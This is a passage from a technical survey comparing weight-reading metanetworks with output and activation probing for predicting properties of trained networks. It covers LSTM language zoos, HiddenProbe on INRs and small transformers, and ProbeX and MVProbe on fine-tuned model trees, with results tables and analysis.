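| Fixed probing | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Adaptive probing | 0.015 | 0.017 |

On the languages, fixed probing has about half the loss of the best weight-reader, and adaptive probing has about a third. The difference between the two probers is less certain, since their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.019 to 0.029 for fixed probing and 0.008 to 0.022 for adaptive probing). Adaptive probing has the widest interval because its training is unstable. The best of the 15 runs reached a very low loss even with a single probe sequence, but other runs did much worse. Using more sequences made training more reliable.

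Average losses also understate the differences on this task. Once the first b has appeared, the rest of the string is fixed, so most steps are easy to predict. An emulator that splits its probability between four and five c's has a high loss at only one or two steps, but it generates many incorrect strings. Herrmann and colleagues therefore compared how often each LSTM and its imitation produced correct strings. The emulator matched the original networks only with the adaptive prober's encodings. This is better evidence for adaptive probing than the overlapping losses.

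On the digits, adaptive probers do no better than fixed ones. A fixed prober can show every network the same 49 tiles and see how it classifies them, and there is no obvious reason to change the later tiles based on how the network classified the earlier ones.

### Why the weight-readers fell behind

Permutation symmetry doesn't explain the weight-readers' higher losses. The DWSNet respects the symmetry exactly, while the encoder for flattened weights showed no sign of having learned it, even after training on reordered copies, yet the two have nearly the same loss on both zoos. By contrast, building in the symmetry had made a very large difference on the INRs of Navon and colleagues.

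Recurrence is a more likely obstacle. An LSTM applies the same weights at every step, and the number of c's it outputs depends on how its state changes over the whole string. A metanetwork that simulated this directly would need at least one round of computation for each layer at each step, or about 40 rounds for a string of 20 letters. The DWSNet in this experiment had only four layers, so it would have had to learn a shorter computation.

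Recurrent weights may also contain much that has no effect on the task. In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) studied small recurrent networks without gates that had learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. He rewrote the matrix of recurrent weights in coordinates that separate its main patterns of activity from the couplings between them, then set groups of couplings to zero. In one network with 72 hidden units, removing one group left accuracy at 100%, while removing another lowered it to about 64%, where chance is 50%. The group that could be removed without loss in that network was essential in networks trained to generate sine waves.

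A symmetric architecture cannot build in this kind of redundancy, because the redundancy is only approximate and varies with the task and the network. It doesn't affect a probing predictor if the probes resemble the task's inputs. Dräger tested few networks and no LSTMs, so his result is only a possible explanation for the losses in the table.

### Identifying the task and predicting other properties

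Herrmann and colleagues then froze the encoders and trained a small classifier on the 16 numbers to predict facts about each LSTM. For comparison, they also trained each encoder from scratch together with its classifier, using only the labels. In both cases the training data included half of the test networks, so the classifier had already seen examples of the unusual languages and angles.

| Zoo | Property | Encoders that did best |
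|---|---|---|
| Languages | Which language the LSTM learned | Adaptive probing after imitation training |
| Languages | Accuracy | Adaptive probing in general |
| Digits | Angle of rotation | Both probers after imitation training; fixed probing with labels only |
| Digits | Accuracy, generalization gap, training step | DWSNet most consistently |

The paper's abstract claims "clear superiority" for probing at identifying the task, and the results support this. The body of the paper acknowledges that the full set of results does not definitively favour any encoder.

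The DWSNet's success at predicting the training step is unsurprising. All the LSTMs followed the same schedule, so the size and spread of their weights probably indicate a lot about how long they had trained, even though the step at which a network was saved is not a property of its function. The result for accuracy is more surprising, because accuracy depends only on the function, and Kahana and colleagues later found that probing predicted it better than a graph metanetwork did for image classifiers. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different networks and probers, and the DWSNet's advantage on the digit zoo is that it performs consistently across three properties.

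Adaptive probing did poorly on the angle of rotation when trained on labels alone. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that labels provide too little feedback for learning good probe sequences. A label is a single number per LSTM, whereas imitation yields an error at every step of 100 recorded sequences. An adaptive prober needs the additional feedback more than a fixed one because changing an early probe affects all the later ones. Fixed probes can learn from labels alone, as they did in this experiment and in Kahana and colleagues' experiment.

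### Whether imitation favours probing

The imitation objective favours probing in one sense, because it rewards an encoder for capturing what a network outputs, and a probing encoder receives those outputs directly. On the languages, it can have the LSTM generate a string and pass on the count of each letter, which is most of what the emulator needs. A weight-reading encoder has to infer the same behaviour from the weights, and is not rewarded for reporting properties that are easy to compute, such as the weights' norm.

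It also makes the language-identification test less independent of the imitation test than it looks. Across all encoders and training runs, the imitation loss had a correlation of about 0.99 with the error in predicting the language, but only about 0.5 with the error in predicting the language networks' accuracy. An encoder that supports good imitation on this zoo will almost certainly identify the language well too.

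However, fixed probing also predicted the angle of rotation best when the encoders learned from labels alone, so the imitation objective can't fully explain its advantage at identifying the task. The case for adaptive probing depends more on imitation.

Weight-readers might also have done better with a different objective. In *Structure Is Not Enough*, Meynent, Melev and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders to compress and reconstruct the weights of small image classifiers. One loss compared the reconstructed weights with the originals, and another compared the outputs of the reconstructed and original networks on 256 images. With only the second loss, the reconstructed networks agreed with the originals less often than with only the first, even though the second directly rewards agreement. Using both losses worked best by far.

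The researchers' analysis suggests this is because the behavioural loss approximately shows which of the remaining weight errors affect the outputs most, but only when the reconstructed weights are close to the originals. Herrmann and colleagues' emulator never has to output weights, so the finding may not carry over to their encoders. Still, it suggests that a fairer comparison would also train the weight-readers to reconstruct weights, then test all the encoders on the same properties.

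An emulator can also perform well while learning nothing about the network it should imitate. With encodings from the parameter transformer, the emulator recognized digits accurately even when the original LSTM could not. Herrmann and colleagues think it had simply learned to classify digits at any angle, because most networks in the zoo favour the correct digit. The high loss of 0.067 revealed the problem, which comparing accuracies on well-trained networks would have missed.

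### What small LSTMs can show

The languages differ only in three whole numbers, which can be worked out from the strings a well-trained LSTM generates. For example, aaaccdddd has three a's, no b's, two c's and four d's, so i = −3, j = −1 and k = 1. A short program could do this without a model zoo or any training, but Herrmann and colleagues did not include such a baseline. It would probably fail on the early snapshots, which generate few correct strings, but it would show how much of the task requires a learned encoder.

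The experiment's more informative result is that gradient descent can discover the strategy. The researchers inspected the probes that several adaptive encoders used on an LSTM trained on this language. Encoders with 12, 22 or 42 rounds had learned on their own to feed in strings of the language. An encoder with seven rounds, too few for even the shortest string, learned nothing meaningful. Twenty-two rounds were enough for every language in the zoo; longer sequences did not improve results and sometimes made training less stable.

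A large language model has no single short string that reveals what it learned, so an adaptive prober would need a different strategy, and the LSTM results don't indicate whether training would find one. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that an encoder trained on superficially different networks will capture only superficial differences, but they think probing has more potential than weight-reading for large models. An LSTM with 1,024 hidden units instead of 32 has roughly a thousand times as many weights between its hidden units, and an encoder for flattened weights grows accordingly, while the probers would stay the same size. Training the probers still requires gradients through every network in the zoo. For models where this is impossible or would take too much compute, the researchers suggest reinforcement learning, which they did not test.

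### Adaptive questions since 2024

Nobody appears to have repeated the LSTM comparison, and research on learning from model zoos still mostly uses fixed probes. Sarangi et al. and *What Linear Probes Miss* both use them, and *The Reference Matters* (2026) also starts from a method that learns its probes and encoder together.

Adaptive questioning has spread to work in which a language model asks the questions. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to describe hidden programs, equations and 46 formal languages, including aⁿbⁿ. Its descriptions stopped improving after about ten randomly chosen examples, but got better when it could also make its own queries, such as asking whether a string belonged to the language.

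The researchers then gave GPT-4o the same queries and answers as ready-made examples, and its descriptions were worse than when it had asked the questions itself. Part of the benefit therefore came from forming and testing a hypothesis rather than from the information in the answers. The theory of query counts instead assumes that the interrogator makes perfect use of every answer, so only the choice of questions matters. The hidden systems were short programs and formulas, not trained networks.

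*AdaptPrint* (2026) tries to determine which known language model runs behind an online service, which is closer to the original problem of picking one network from a list. Some of its questions are the same for every candidate. In others, the candidates continue the service's own answer from the middle or respond to a follow-up question about it.

*RevengeBench* (2026) measures how much such questions help language models reconstruct game-playing programs from their behavior. The benchmark compares attempts with and without the chance to run experiments, for four models and five games. Experiments brought the reconstructed program's actions closer to the original's in 16 of the 20 combinations, but reduced the distance between them by only 0.013 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.046. DeepSeek v4 Pro improved in all five games, by 0.052 on average. Some weaker models did worse with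 experiments, which used up their budget without producing information they could act on.

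## Experiments that also record hidden activations

ProbeGen and the LSTM probers of Herrmann and colleagues use only a network's outputs. An analyst with the network file can also record how each hidden neuron responds. Sarangi and colleagues proved that such recordings reduce the number of probes needed to identify a network, and also tested whether these recordings improve predictions. Their paper is from September 2026, so other groups have had only weeks to check its results.

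### How HiddenProbe works

Their predictor, HiddenProbe, processes an INR as follows.

1. Two shared linear layers turn 128 learned codes into 128 pairs of coordinates, much as in ProbeGen. A final tanh keeps the coordinates between −1 and 1, the range in which such INRs usually store their image.
2. HiddenProbe runs the INR at these points and records the values of all 64 hidden neurons and three colour outputs.
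3. It describes each neuron by its 128 responses and their mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum. It adds a marker for the neuron's layer, but none for its position in the layer.
4. A small transformer processes the 64 neuron descriptions together with one description of the outputs, and a final network predicts the class of the image.

The transformer does not use the order of the neurons in a layer, so files that store the same INR with its neurons in a different order get the same prediction. Training adjusts the codes, the linear layers, the transformer and the final network together.

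For convolutional classifiers, HiddenProbe uses 128 learned images as probes and pools the channels of each layer into one vector before combining the layers. For small transformers trained on MNIST, it uses 64 learned images and 192 sequences of learned vectors. These sequences appear to enter the network after its embedding layer. If so, the analyst must feed values into the network's interior as well as read activations from it.

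### Why activations are easier to handle than weights

Consider a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. The weight matrix between them has one row per neuron in the second layer and one column per neuron in the first:

| File | Weights between the layers | First-layer activations | Second-layer activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2), (3, 4) | (5, 7) | (1, 9) |
| First layer swapped | (2, 1), (4, 3) | (7, 5) | (1, 9) |
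| Second layer swapped | (3, 4), (1, 2) | (5, 7) | (9, 1) |
| Both swapped | (4, 3), (2, 1) | (7, 5) | (9, 1) |

Reordering the neurons in either of the two layers that a weight matrix connects changes the matrix, but the order of each list of activations depends only on its own layer. In the notation of Dayan and colleagues, reordering turns the weight matrix Wᵢ of layer i into Pᵢᵀ Wᵢ Pᵢ₋₁, where Pᵢ and Pᵢ₋₁ are the permutation matrices for the two layers, and turns the activations xᵢ into Pᵢᵀ xᵢ.

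A predictor can therefore treat each layer's activations as an unordered set, for which standard architectures exist. Treating the entries of a weight matrix this way would lose track of which weights belong to the same neuron. The sets of activations don't include the connections between layers, but those connections affect how the second layer's responses vary with the first layer's.

Attention layers have another redundancy that HiddenProbe avoids. The attention scores depend on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, and different pairs of matrices can have the same product. If both are single numbers, for example, 2 and 3 give the same product as 4 and 1.5. In general, one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and compensate in the key matrix. A weight-reading method for transformers has to account for these equivalent weights, but HiddenProbe records the output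 of each block, which is the same for all of them.

However, recording hidden activations brings back some redundancies that output probing avoids. Flipping a neuron's sign in a sine INR, for example, leaves the output unchanged but changes the neuron's responses from v to −v. HiddenProbe has to learn from examples that these flips don't affect the output, and likewise for the rescaling of ReLU neurons in classifiers.

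### Reconstructing known networks

Sarangi and colleagues also tested how useful hidden activations are without a model zoo. They took networks with known weights and trained copies to imitate them, using either the outputs alone or the activations of every layer. With the activations, they could fit each layer separately, using the recorded values as its inputs and targets.

For a stack of two attention layers, nine probes were enough to make an essentially exact copy when the activations were available, compared with about 31 when only the outputs were. The researchers' theorem assumes 21 probes with access to the activations, more than this case needed. For a small tanh network, the activations again allowed an almost exact copy, while outputs alone left a much larger error even with more probes. Copying from outputs alone failed completely for a ReLU network whose function is a sawtooth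 with many kinks, a case the researchers acknowledge is unusual.

Recording hidden activations provides more information per probe and also divides one hard fitting problem into several easy ones. These experiments don't show how much each of these effects contributes. Easier fitting could help even when the outputs determine the function, because gradient descent can still fail to find the right weights.

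### Images stored in INRs

The benchmarks for INRs add CIFAR-10 colour photographs to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In the augmented version of CIFAR-10, the training set contains several INRs of each image. The scores below are classification accuracies.

| Method | Information used | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleGMN | Weights | 0.966 | 0.808 | 0.388 | 0.570 |
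| Neural functional transformer | Weights | – | – | – | 0.634 |
| ProbeGen | Outputs | 0.984 | 0.877 | 0.570 | 0.563 |
| HiddenProbe | Outputs and hidden activations | 0.986 | 0.886 | 0.580 | 0.606 |

On the first three datasets, HiddenProbe leads ProbeGen by a point or less, which is under twice the standard error of the difference. On CIFAR-10, ProbeGen leads ScaleGMN by 18 points, so most of the advantage over weight-reading comes from running the INR rather than from recording its hidden activations. On augmented CIFAR-10, HiddenProbe leads ProbeGen by 4 points, much more than noise would explain.

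Augmentation raises ScaleGMN's accuracy by 18 points and HiddenProbe's by almost 3, but does not raise ProbeGen's. The additional copies may mainly train a predictor to ignore certain differences in the weights. Those differences barely affect the outputs that ProbeGen receives, so ProbeGen would gain little from the copies. The differences do affect hidden activations, which may be why HiddenProbe gains a little, but nobody has tested this explanation.

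The best score on augmented CIFAR-10 comes from *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023). Its encoder reads an INR's weights and produces one vector for each patch of the image. A decoder turns each vector into the weights of a new INR for that patch. Training compares the values of the new and original INRs at points in the image. After this training, a separate classifier learns the classes from the vectors. The finished predictor reads only weights, but its training requires running every INR.

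Reconstruction alone does not explain the high score. An older type of encoder, based on linear layers, reached 0.454 with the same procedure, slightly less than the 0.466 it had reached without reconstruction. *Neural Functional Transformers* also reports scores that are missing from the HiddenProbe comparison, 0.985 on MNIST and 0.793 on Fashion-MNIST. The Fashion-MNIST score is 9 points below HiddenProbe's, although the two papers used separately trained INRs.

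That problem affects much of the comparison. Sarangi and colleagues copied most baseline scores from earlier papers and ran ProbeGen themselves only where no score existed. For those runs, they tuned ProbeGen and HiddenProbe in the same way, trying 27 combinations of learning rate and schedule on validation data.

They also left out a weight-reading method with even higher scores. In *End-to-End Implicit Neural Representations for Classification*, Gielisse and van Gemert (2025) reached 98.8% on MNIST, 90.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 59.6% on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary transformer that reads the weights. Augmentation and a larger transformer raised the CIFAR-10 score to 64.7%. As in Janik and Byra's experiments, all INRs start from the same weights, which are learned partly from the classification errors.

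Gielisse and van Gemert measured how much this influence matters. In one test on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 42% to 56% but also increased the squared error of the stored images roughly sixteenfold. Like Janik and Byra's result, theirs applies only to people who make their own INRs.

### Accuracy of image classifiers

Sarangi and colleagues used all four parts of the Small CNN Zoo, as well as Wild Park, for predicting test accuracy. One part of the zoo consists of classifiers for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The scores are values of Kendall's tau.

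| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR10-GS | Wild Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.926 | 0.915 | 0.843 | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Neural functional network (NFN) | 0.942 | 0.935 | 0.931 | 0.934 | – |
| Neural Graphs without probes | – | – | 0.872 | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| ProbeGen | 0.954 | 0.947 | 0.873 | 0.957 | 0.932 |
| HiddenProbe | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.940 |

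HiddenProbe has the highest score on all five, though its lead over ProbeGen on Wild Park is within the noise. Some of the comparisons also include few methods. ScaleGMN, for example, has a score only on CIFAR10-GS.

SVHN is the only one of these datasets on which a weight-reading method beats ProbeGen. ProbeGen puts about 6.4% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 3.5% for the NFN and 2.2% for HiddenProbe. The advantage over ProbeGen is specific to the NFN among weight-reading methods. Seven others, from layer statistics to recent graph networks, score between 0.843 and 0.872, about the same as ProbeGen or worse.

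They include a second version of the NFN, which scores 0.856. The version in the table treats only hidden neurons as interchangeable, while the second also treats input and output neurons that way, then adds markers to tell them apart. *Neural Functional Transformers* suggests that the table's version may suit accuracy prediction better, but that doesn't explain why the gap between the versions is 0.075 on SVHN and at most 0.013 on the other datasets.

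Differences in expressive power are also an unlikely cause, since Dayan and colleagues proved that both versions can approximate the same targets. The NFN and HiddenProbe seem to detect something about the SVHN networks that the other methods don't, and none of these papers identifies it. Repeating the NFN result would be a good start, because it averages only two runs.

### Accuracy of small transformers

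Output probing loses most clearly to weight reading on two zoos of small transformers, one that classifies MNIST digits and one that classifies AGNews articles by topic. The weight-reading methods in this comparison are versions of Transformer-NFN, a metanetwork designed for the symmetries of attention. The researchers also repeated the comparison on subsets that exclude weaker networks. The strictest subset keeps only networks with at least 80% accuracy.

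| Method | MNIST, all | MNIST, 80% and above | AGNews, all | AGNews, 80% and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened weights | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.879 | 0.862 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.860 | 0.884 | 0.859 | 0.872 |
| Transformer-NFN | 0.905 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.890 |
| Best later version of Transformer-NFN | 0.911 | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.896 |
| ProbeGen | 0.898 | 0.851 | 0.885 | 0.855 |
| HiddenProbe | 0.920 | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.901 |

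ProbeGen trails Transformer-NFN on both zoos. Among the accurate networks, it even trails flattened weights and boosted trees, neither of which has the symmetry built in. HiddenProbe scores highest in every column, but on the full AGNews zoo its lead over the best Transformer-NFN is only 0.002, about the size of its standard error.

Sarangi and colleagues don't explain why ProbeGen falls behind. The following explanations are conjectures.

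- **Confidence.** Kahana and colleagues found that the spread of a network's class probabilities was a good guide to its accuracy in Wild Park. It may be less useful once the poor networks are gone. On MNIST, ProbeGen loses 0.047 when the zoo shrinks to the accurate networks, while Transformer-NFN loses only 0.017.
- **Traces of training.** Learning rate, regularization and training time affect both accuracy and the size of the weights. A weight-reading method can use this correlation even if it learns little about how the network works. The good results of such simple methods fit this explanation.
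- **Unsuitable probes.** Learned vectors for a news classifier need not correspond to any words, so the responses may say little about real articles. This would affect AGNews more than MNIST, and ProbeGen's deficit on the full zoo is indeed larger there (0.025 compared with 0.007).

If the second conjecture is right, HiddenProbe may improve on ProbeGen partly because hidden activations, unlike outputs, reveal the scale of the weights, which carries some information about training. That part of the improvement would not come from a better description of the function.

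One could test this by randomly rescaling the neurons of ReLU classifiers in a way that preserves each classifier's function and therefore its accuracy. If HiddenProbe's predictions got much worse, that would show that they depend heavily on the size of the activations. Sarangi and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Number of probes, running time and access

Sarangi and colleagues varied the number of probes from 16 to 256. HiddenProbe generally improved with more probes, and ProbeGen improved less. HiddenProbe did about as well as ProbeGen or better with at most half as many probes. But each point in this comparison is a single training run. The standard errors on Fashion-MNIST imply that individual runs differ by about 0.01, which is also about the difference between the two methods' average scores.

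A method that uses half as many probes can still collect more data if it also records hidden activations. With 128 probes on an INR, ProbeGen receives 384 output values, while HiddenProbe records these and at least 8,192 hidden values. The two predictors have the same number of adjustable parameters, about 0.4 million for MNIST, so HiddenProbe's gains don't come from a larger predictor.

The researchers also timed six methods on the 55,000 training INRs for MNIST:

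| Method | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| NFN | 91 |
| Flattened weights | 103 |
| ProbeGen | 109 |
| HiddenProbe | 156 |
| Neural functional transformer | 165 |
| DWSNet | 175 |

Recording and processing the activations makes HiddenProbe about 43% slower than ProbeGen. The NFN is faster than both, so reading weights isn't always slower, even though Neural Graphs needs far more arithmetic than ProbeGen. The differences may be small because the networks are tiny. If loading the data takes most of the time, the figures are weak evidence of how the methods would compare on larger models.

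All the networks in these experiments are small. The transformers have two blocks with 32 channels each. Sarangi and colleagues leave language models to future work. For a model with 80 layers of 8,192 channels, 128 probes of one token each would produce about 84 million hidden values, so a predictor would need to select or compress them.

HiddenProbe's results are evidence that people who have a network's weights can benefit from running it. They don't support testing a network from outside, because HiddenProbe needs access to the network's internals. The transformer results are also evidence against relying on outputs alone when the weights are available.

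### Combining weights with activations

Before HiddenProbe, *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (2024) attached activations from every layer to the nodes of its weight graph. HiddenProbe keeps the activations but drops the graph. It still scores higher than Neural Graphs with 128 probes on all four shared benchmarks, by 1 point on MNIST and 14 points on Fashion-MNIST.

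Much of HiddenProbe's advantage may come from better probes or an easier way of processing the responses, since even ProbeGen beats Neural Graphs with probes. The advantage therefore doesn't mean that the weights are useless once the activations are known.

The gain from adding probes in Neural Graphs is easier to interpret. The weights and architecture already determine the network's activations on any input, so the probes add no new information and must help by making the existing information easier to learn from.

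Adding weights to activations could supply new information, particularly about parameter-level properties, because a few probes may leave some weights undetermined. Weights are also useful when the task is to change a network. Kofinas and colleagues found that probes helped their metanetwork edit INRs, a task in which it had to output a change for every weight.

For predicting accuracy or image class, HiddenProbe has not been compared with a version that also receives the weights and uses the same probes and tuning. We therefore cannot tell from the published scores whether weights add anything to a full record of the activations.

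## Tests on large fine-tuned checkpoints

Researchers trained the small networks in these experiments specifically to study them. Models on public hubs can have hundreds of millions of weights or more, and most come from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. In *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?*, Kahana, Nathan and colleagues (2025) analyzed the documentation of 1.2 million models on Hugging Face. Over 30% had no documentation page, and another 28.9% had a page that was empty or contained only the unfilled template.

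Both approaches are hard to apply at this scale. For a transformer with 85 million parameters, Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, count about 84,000 neuron nodes, so a graph metanetwork that compares every node with every other has to process about 7 billion pairs. Learning the probes requires computing gradients through every model in the zoo. Output probing also requires the models to share the same classes, but on a model hub one classifier may separate dogs from cats and another lions from dogs.

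### Models with a common ancestor

Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, found that reading weights is much easier when the models descend from the same base model. They call a base model and all its direct and indirect fine-tunes a Model Tree. Two models belong to different trees if their base models were trained separately, even if they have the same architecture.

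To test the effect of a shared starting point, the researchers trained two groups of 500 small residual networks. Each network learned 25 classes, chosen at random from the same 50. In one group, every network started from its own random weights. In the other, all networks started from a single network that had trained for one epoch on 25 unrelated classes. A linear classifier then predicted from each network's weights whether it had learned each of the 50 classes. The predictions were 84.4% accurate for the networks with a shared start and 50.2% accurate, which is chance level, for the others.

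A little algebra shows why a shared start helps. Write a weight matrix as X = X₀ + D, where X₀ holds the starting weights and D the changes from training. A linear classifier with coefficients W computes

Σ Wᵢⱼ Xᵢⱼ = Σ Wᵢⱼ X₀ᵢⱼ + Σ Wᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ

The first sum on the right is the same for every model within a tree, so the classifier can ignore it there, but it varies across trees for reasons unrelated to the classes. The changes D are also easier to compare within a tree, because the shared start reduces the neuron-ordering problem, as it did for Janik and Byra's INRs. The experiment doesn't show whether the epoch of shared training mattered, since starting from the same random weights might have been enough.

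Training on more models from the tested tree improved the predictions, but adding models from other trees made them worse. Accuracy was 84.4% with 350 models from the tested tree, 75.2% after models from a second tree were added, 68.6% with three trees, and 72.4% with four.

Janik and Byra deliberately gave their models a shared starting point, whereas models on hubs often share one because people fine-tune the same base models. Horwitz and colleagues examined about 250,000 Hugging Face models with a known base and found that 20 trees contain half of them, and that the 196 trees with at least 100 models contain over 70%. These figures come from a documentation field that names the base model, so they may not describe the undocumented models that an analyst most needs to identify.

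### How ProbeX reads a single layer

Even a linear classifier gets very large on such models. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix and 100 classes, it needs 768 × 768 × 100, or about 59 million, coefficients. ProbeX, the method of Horwitz and colleagues, reduces this to 2.3 million by multiplying the matrix X by learned vectors u₁, …, u₁₂₈:

y = T · Σ Mₗ σ(Vᵀ X uₗ)

1. Each product X uₗ is a list of 768 numbers.
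2. The matrix V, which all the vectors share, shortens the list to 128 numbers, to which ProbeX applies ReLU (σ).
3. A separate small matrix Mₗ for each vector processes the result.
4. ProbeX adds up the 128 results, and the matrix T turns the sum into one score per class.

Training adjusts the vectors and all these matrices together, and takes under ten minutes per layer on a small GPU. The researchers repeat it for every layer and keep the layer that works best on validation data.

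ProbeX is a form of layer probing, which does not run the network. Its vectors need not resemble anything the layer receives in use, and the method does not use the other layers. Horwitz and colleagues call the vectors probes and describe ProbeX as a blend of weight-reading and input-probing, but they also prove that, with enough vectors and no σ, it can compute exactly what a linear classifier on the raw weights can. If the vectors are (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, their products with the matrix are its columns.

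ProbeX reads weights, so rescaling or reordering neurons can change its results even when the network's function stays the same. If a weight matrix X has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), its product with the vector (1, 1) is (3, 7), and swapping the rows gives (7, 3). This causes little trouble within a tree because fine-tuning normally keeps the neurons in the same order.

To handle models from several trees, the researchers train one ProbeX "expert" per tree. A router measures the distance between a model's weights and the average weights of each tree, then sends the model to the expert for the nearest tree. The routing was correct for every model they tested.

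### Scores on Model Jungle

To test ProbeX, Horwitz and colleagues built Model Jungle, a collection of 14,000 fine-tuned models in five trees. Four of the trees contain 1,000 image classifiers each. One of these four descends from ResNet-101, a convolutional network, and the other three descend from vision transformers with the same architecture but different pre-training (DINO, MAE or supervised). Each classifier was fine-tuned on 50 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, with both the classes and the training settings chosen at random. The predictor predicts whether the classifier was trained on each of the 100 classes, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

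| Method | ResNet-101 | DINO | MAE | Supervised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 63.1% | 51.1% | 50.2% | 52.2% |
| Linear classifier on one layer | 71.3% | 61.4% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| ProbeX | 84.2% | 70.5% | 76.5% | 88.5% |

Layer statistics, which predicted the accuracy of small classifiers well, are close to chance on the transformers. ProbeX is clearly better than both baselines, but 70.5% on DINO still means about 30 wrong answers per model. Neural Graphs was also tested, but even on a single layer only a reduced version fit on a 24 GB GPU, and its results were near random. The comparison therefore includes no working equivariant metanetwork.

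It includes no output probing either. An analyst with labelled CIFAR-100 images could run each classifier on them and check which classes make one output respond strongly and consistently. This would probably work very well on accurate classifiers, and it is the natural baseline for judging whether reading the weights is worthwhile.

The fifth tree contains 10,000 versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Each was fine-tuned on five to ten photographs of one ImageNet class using LoRA, a low-compute method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns an update BA, where A and B are two thin matrices. Multiplying the two matrices before applying ProbeX removed the same kind of redundancy that exists in attention's query and key matrices.

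On these models, ProbeX learned to match each update with its class name's text embedding, a list of numbers produced by the image-and-text model CLIP. It can then name a class that was absent from its training data by choosing the candidate name with the closest embedding. In a subset with 200 classes and 25 models per class, it identified the correct class for 97.3% of models from the training classes. For models from 30 held-out classes, it chose the correct name from the 30 candidates 89.8% of the time.

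A second subset has 1,000 classes with only five models each. ProbeX identified 29.6% of models from the training classes, fewer than the linear classifier's 38.2%. On 150 held-out classes, ProbeX scored 50.5% and the linear classifier scored 34.3%. The researchers could not get generalization to held-out classes to work for the image classifiers. They suspect that Stable Diffusion's text-processing layers make it possible.

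### What a single view leaves out

*What Linear Probes Miss* identifies a blind spot in ProbeX. Let X have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let Z have the rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). Multiplying X by the vector (1, 1) gives (3, 7). Adding Z changes the first row of X to (2, 1), but the product is still (3, 7), because Z times (1, 1) is zero. In general, if the columns of U are the learned vectors, then

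(X + Z)U = XU whenever ZU = 0

Probing a 768-column matrix with 128 vectors can miss changes to a row in 640 of its dimensions. Training can determine which 128 dimensions remain visible, so this limit matters only if those dimensions don't contain enough of the useful differences.

The remedy proposed in the paper, MVProbe, adds three more views of the same matrix. One multiplies the transposed matrix, which exchanges rows and columns. The other two use Gram matrices, whose entries are dot products between pairs of rows or pairs of columns. The Gram matrix XXᵀ measures how similar the incoming weights of each two neurons are. In the example, with the vector (1, 1) throughout, all three additional views detect the change:

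| View | Result for X | Result for X + Z |
|---|---|---|
| Rows, Xu | (3, 7) | (3, 7) |
| Columns, Xᵀv | (4, 6) | (5, 5) |
| Row Gram matrix, XXᵀw | (16, 36) | (15, 35) |
| Column Gram matrix, XᵀXz | (24, 34) | (27, 31) |

MVProbe avoids computing a whole Gram matrix by calculating Xᵀw first and then multiplying the result by X, so each additional step takes about as much computation as a ProbeX product. The four views still cannot distinguish all matrices, because with 128 vectors each, they return 393,216 numbers for a 768 × 768 matrix, which has 589,824 entries.

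The paper reports these accuracies on the Model Jungle classifiers, each an average over five runs:

| Method | ResNet-101 | DINO | MAE | Supervised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeX | 81.6% | 72.5% | 77.1% | 88.1% |
| ProbeX with four times as many vectors | 87.2% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 90.3% |
| MVProbe, row view only | 90.4% | 74.2% | 78.4% | 89.1% |
| MVProbe, all four views | 92.2% | 78.3% | 81.6% | 92.3% |

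MVProbe improves on ProbeX by 10.6 points on ResNet-101 and by 4 to 6 points on the transformers. On ResNet-101, the blind spot explains little of the gain. The row view alone accounts for 8.8 of the 10.6 points, although it has the same blind spot as ProbeX. The ResNet matrix has 256 columns, so the enlarged ProbeX can cover every direction with its 512 vectors, but it still scores 5 points less than MVProbe.

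The more likely reason is how MVProbe processes the products. ProbeX reduces each product to 128 numbers early on, while MVProbe standardizes the products and passes them in full to a much larger layer. Based on the dimensions in the paper, this layer has about 17 million weights for the row view of ResNet-101, compared with 2.3 million in all of ProbeX. On the transformers, the row view alone gains less than 2 points, so the extra views, or their extra weights, matter more there.

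The choice of layer matters too. MVProbe did better than ProbeX on 311 of the 327 layers in the four trees, with the share ranging from 93.2% of layers for MAE to 97.3% for DINO. ProbeX reached 83.2% on a different ResNet-101 layer from the one in the main comparison, which narrows the gap between the two methods' best layers to about 9 points. MVProbe averages only 54% in the early layers of ResNet-101.

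The difference is largest on the Stable Diffusion updates with 1,000 classes, where MVProbe raises accuracy on the training classes from 35.8% to 97.9%. With 200 classes, ProbeX does well on its best layer but scores only 16.0% on a weaker layer. On that weaker layer, using just the row and column views gives 13.6% accuracy, while using all four views gives 88.8%.

Missing information can't be the reason for the failure of the row and column views. The updates have rank 16, and for a matrix of such low rank, these two views generally determine every entry:

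X = (XU)(VᵀXU)⁺(VᵀX)

Here ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalized matrix inverse. The Gram views must therefore make the information easier to learn from. This may be because LoRA training usually initializes the input side of the update randomly, so models of the same class may differ there by something like a rotation R. The row Gram matrix cancels such a rotation, since (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XXᵀ, but the column Gram matrix does not.

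One of the paper's measurements is consistent with this, though the paper doesn't test it. On the same layer, the researchers compared pairs of models by how similar their row-Gram results were. A pair from the same class was more similar than a pair from different classes 98.9% of the time. With the column Gram matrix, the figure was 50.0%, which is chance level.

### Describing each output separately

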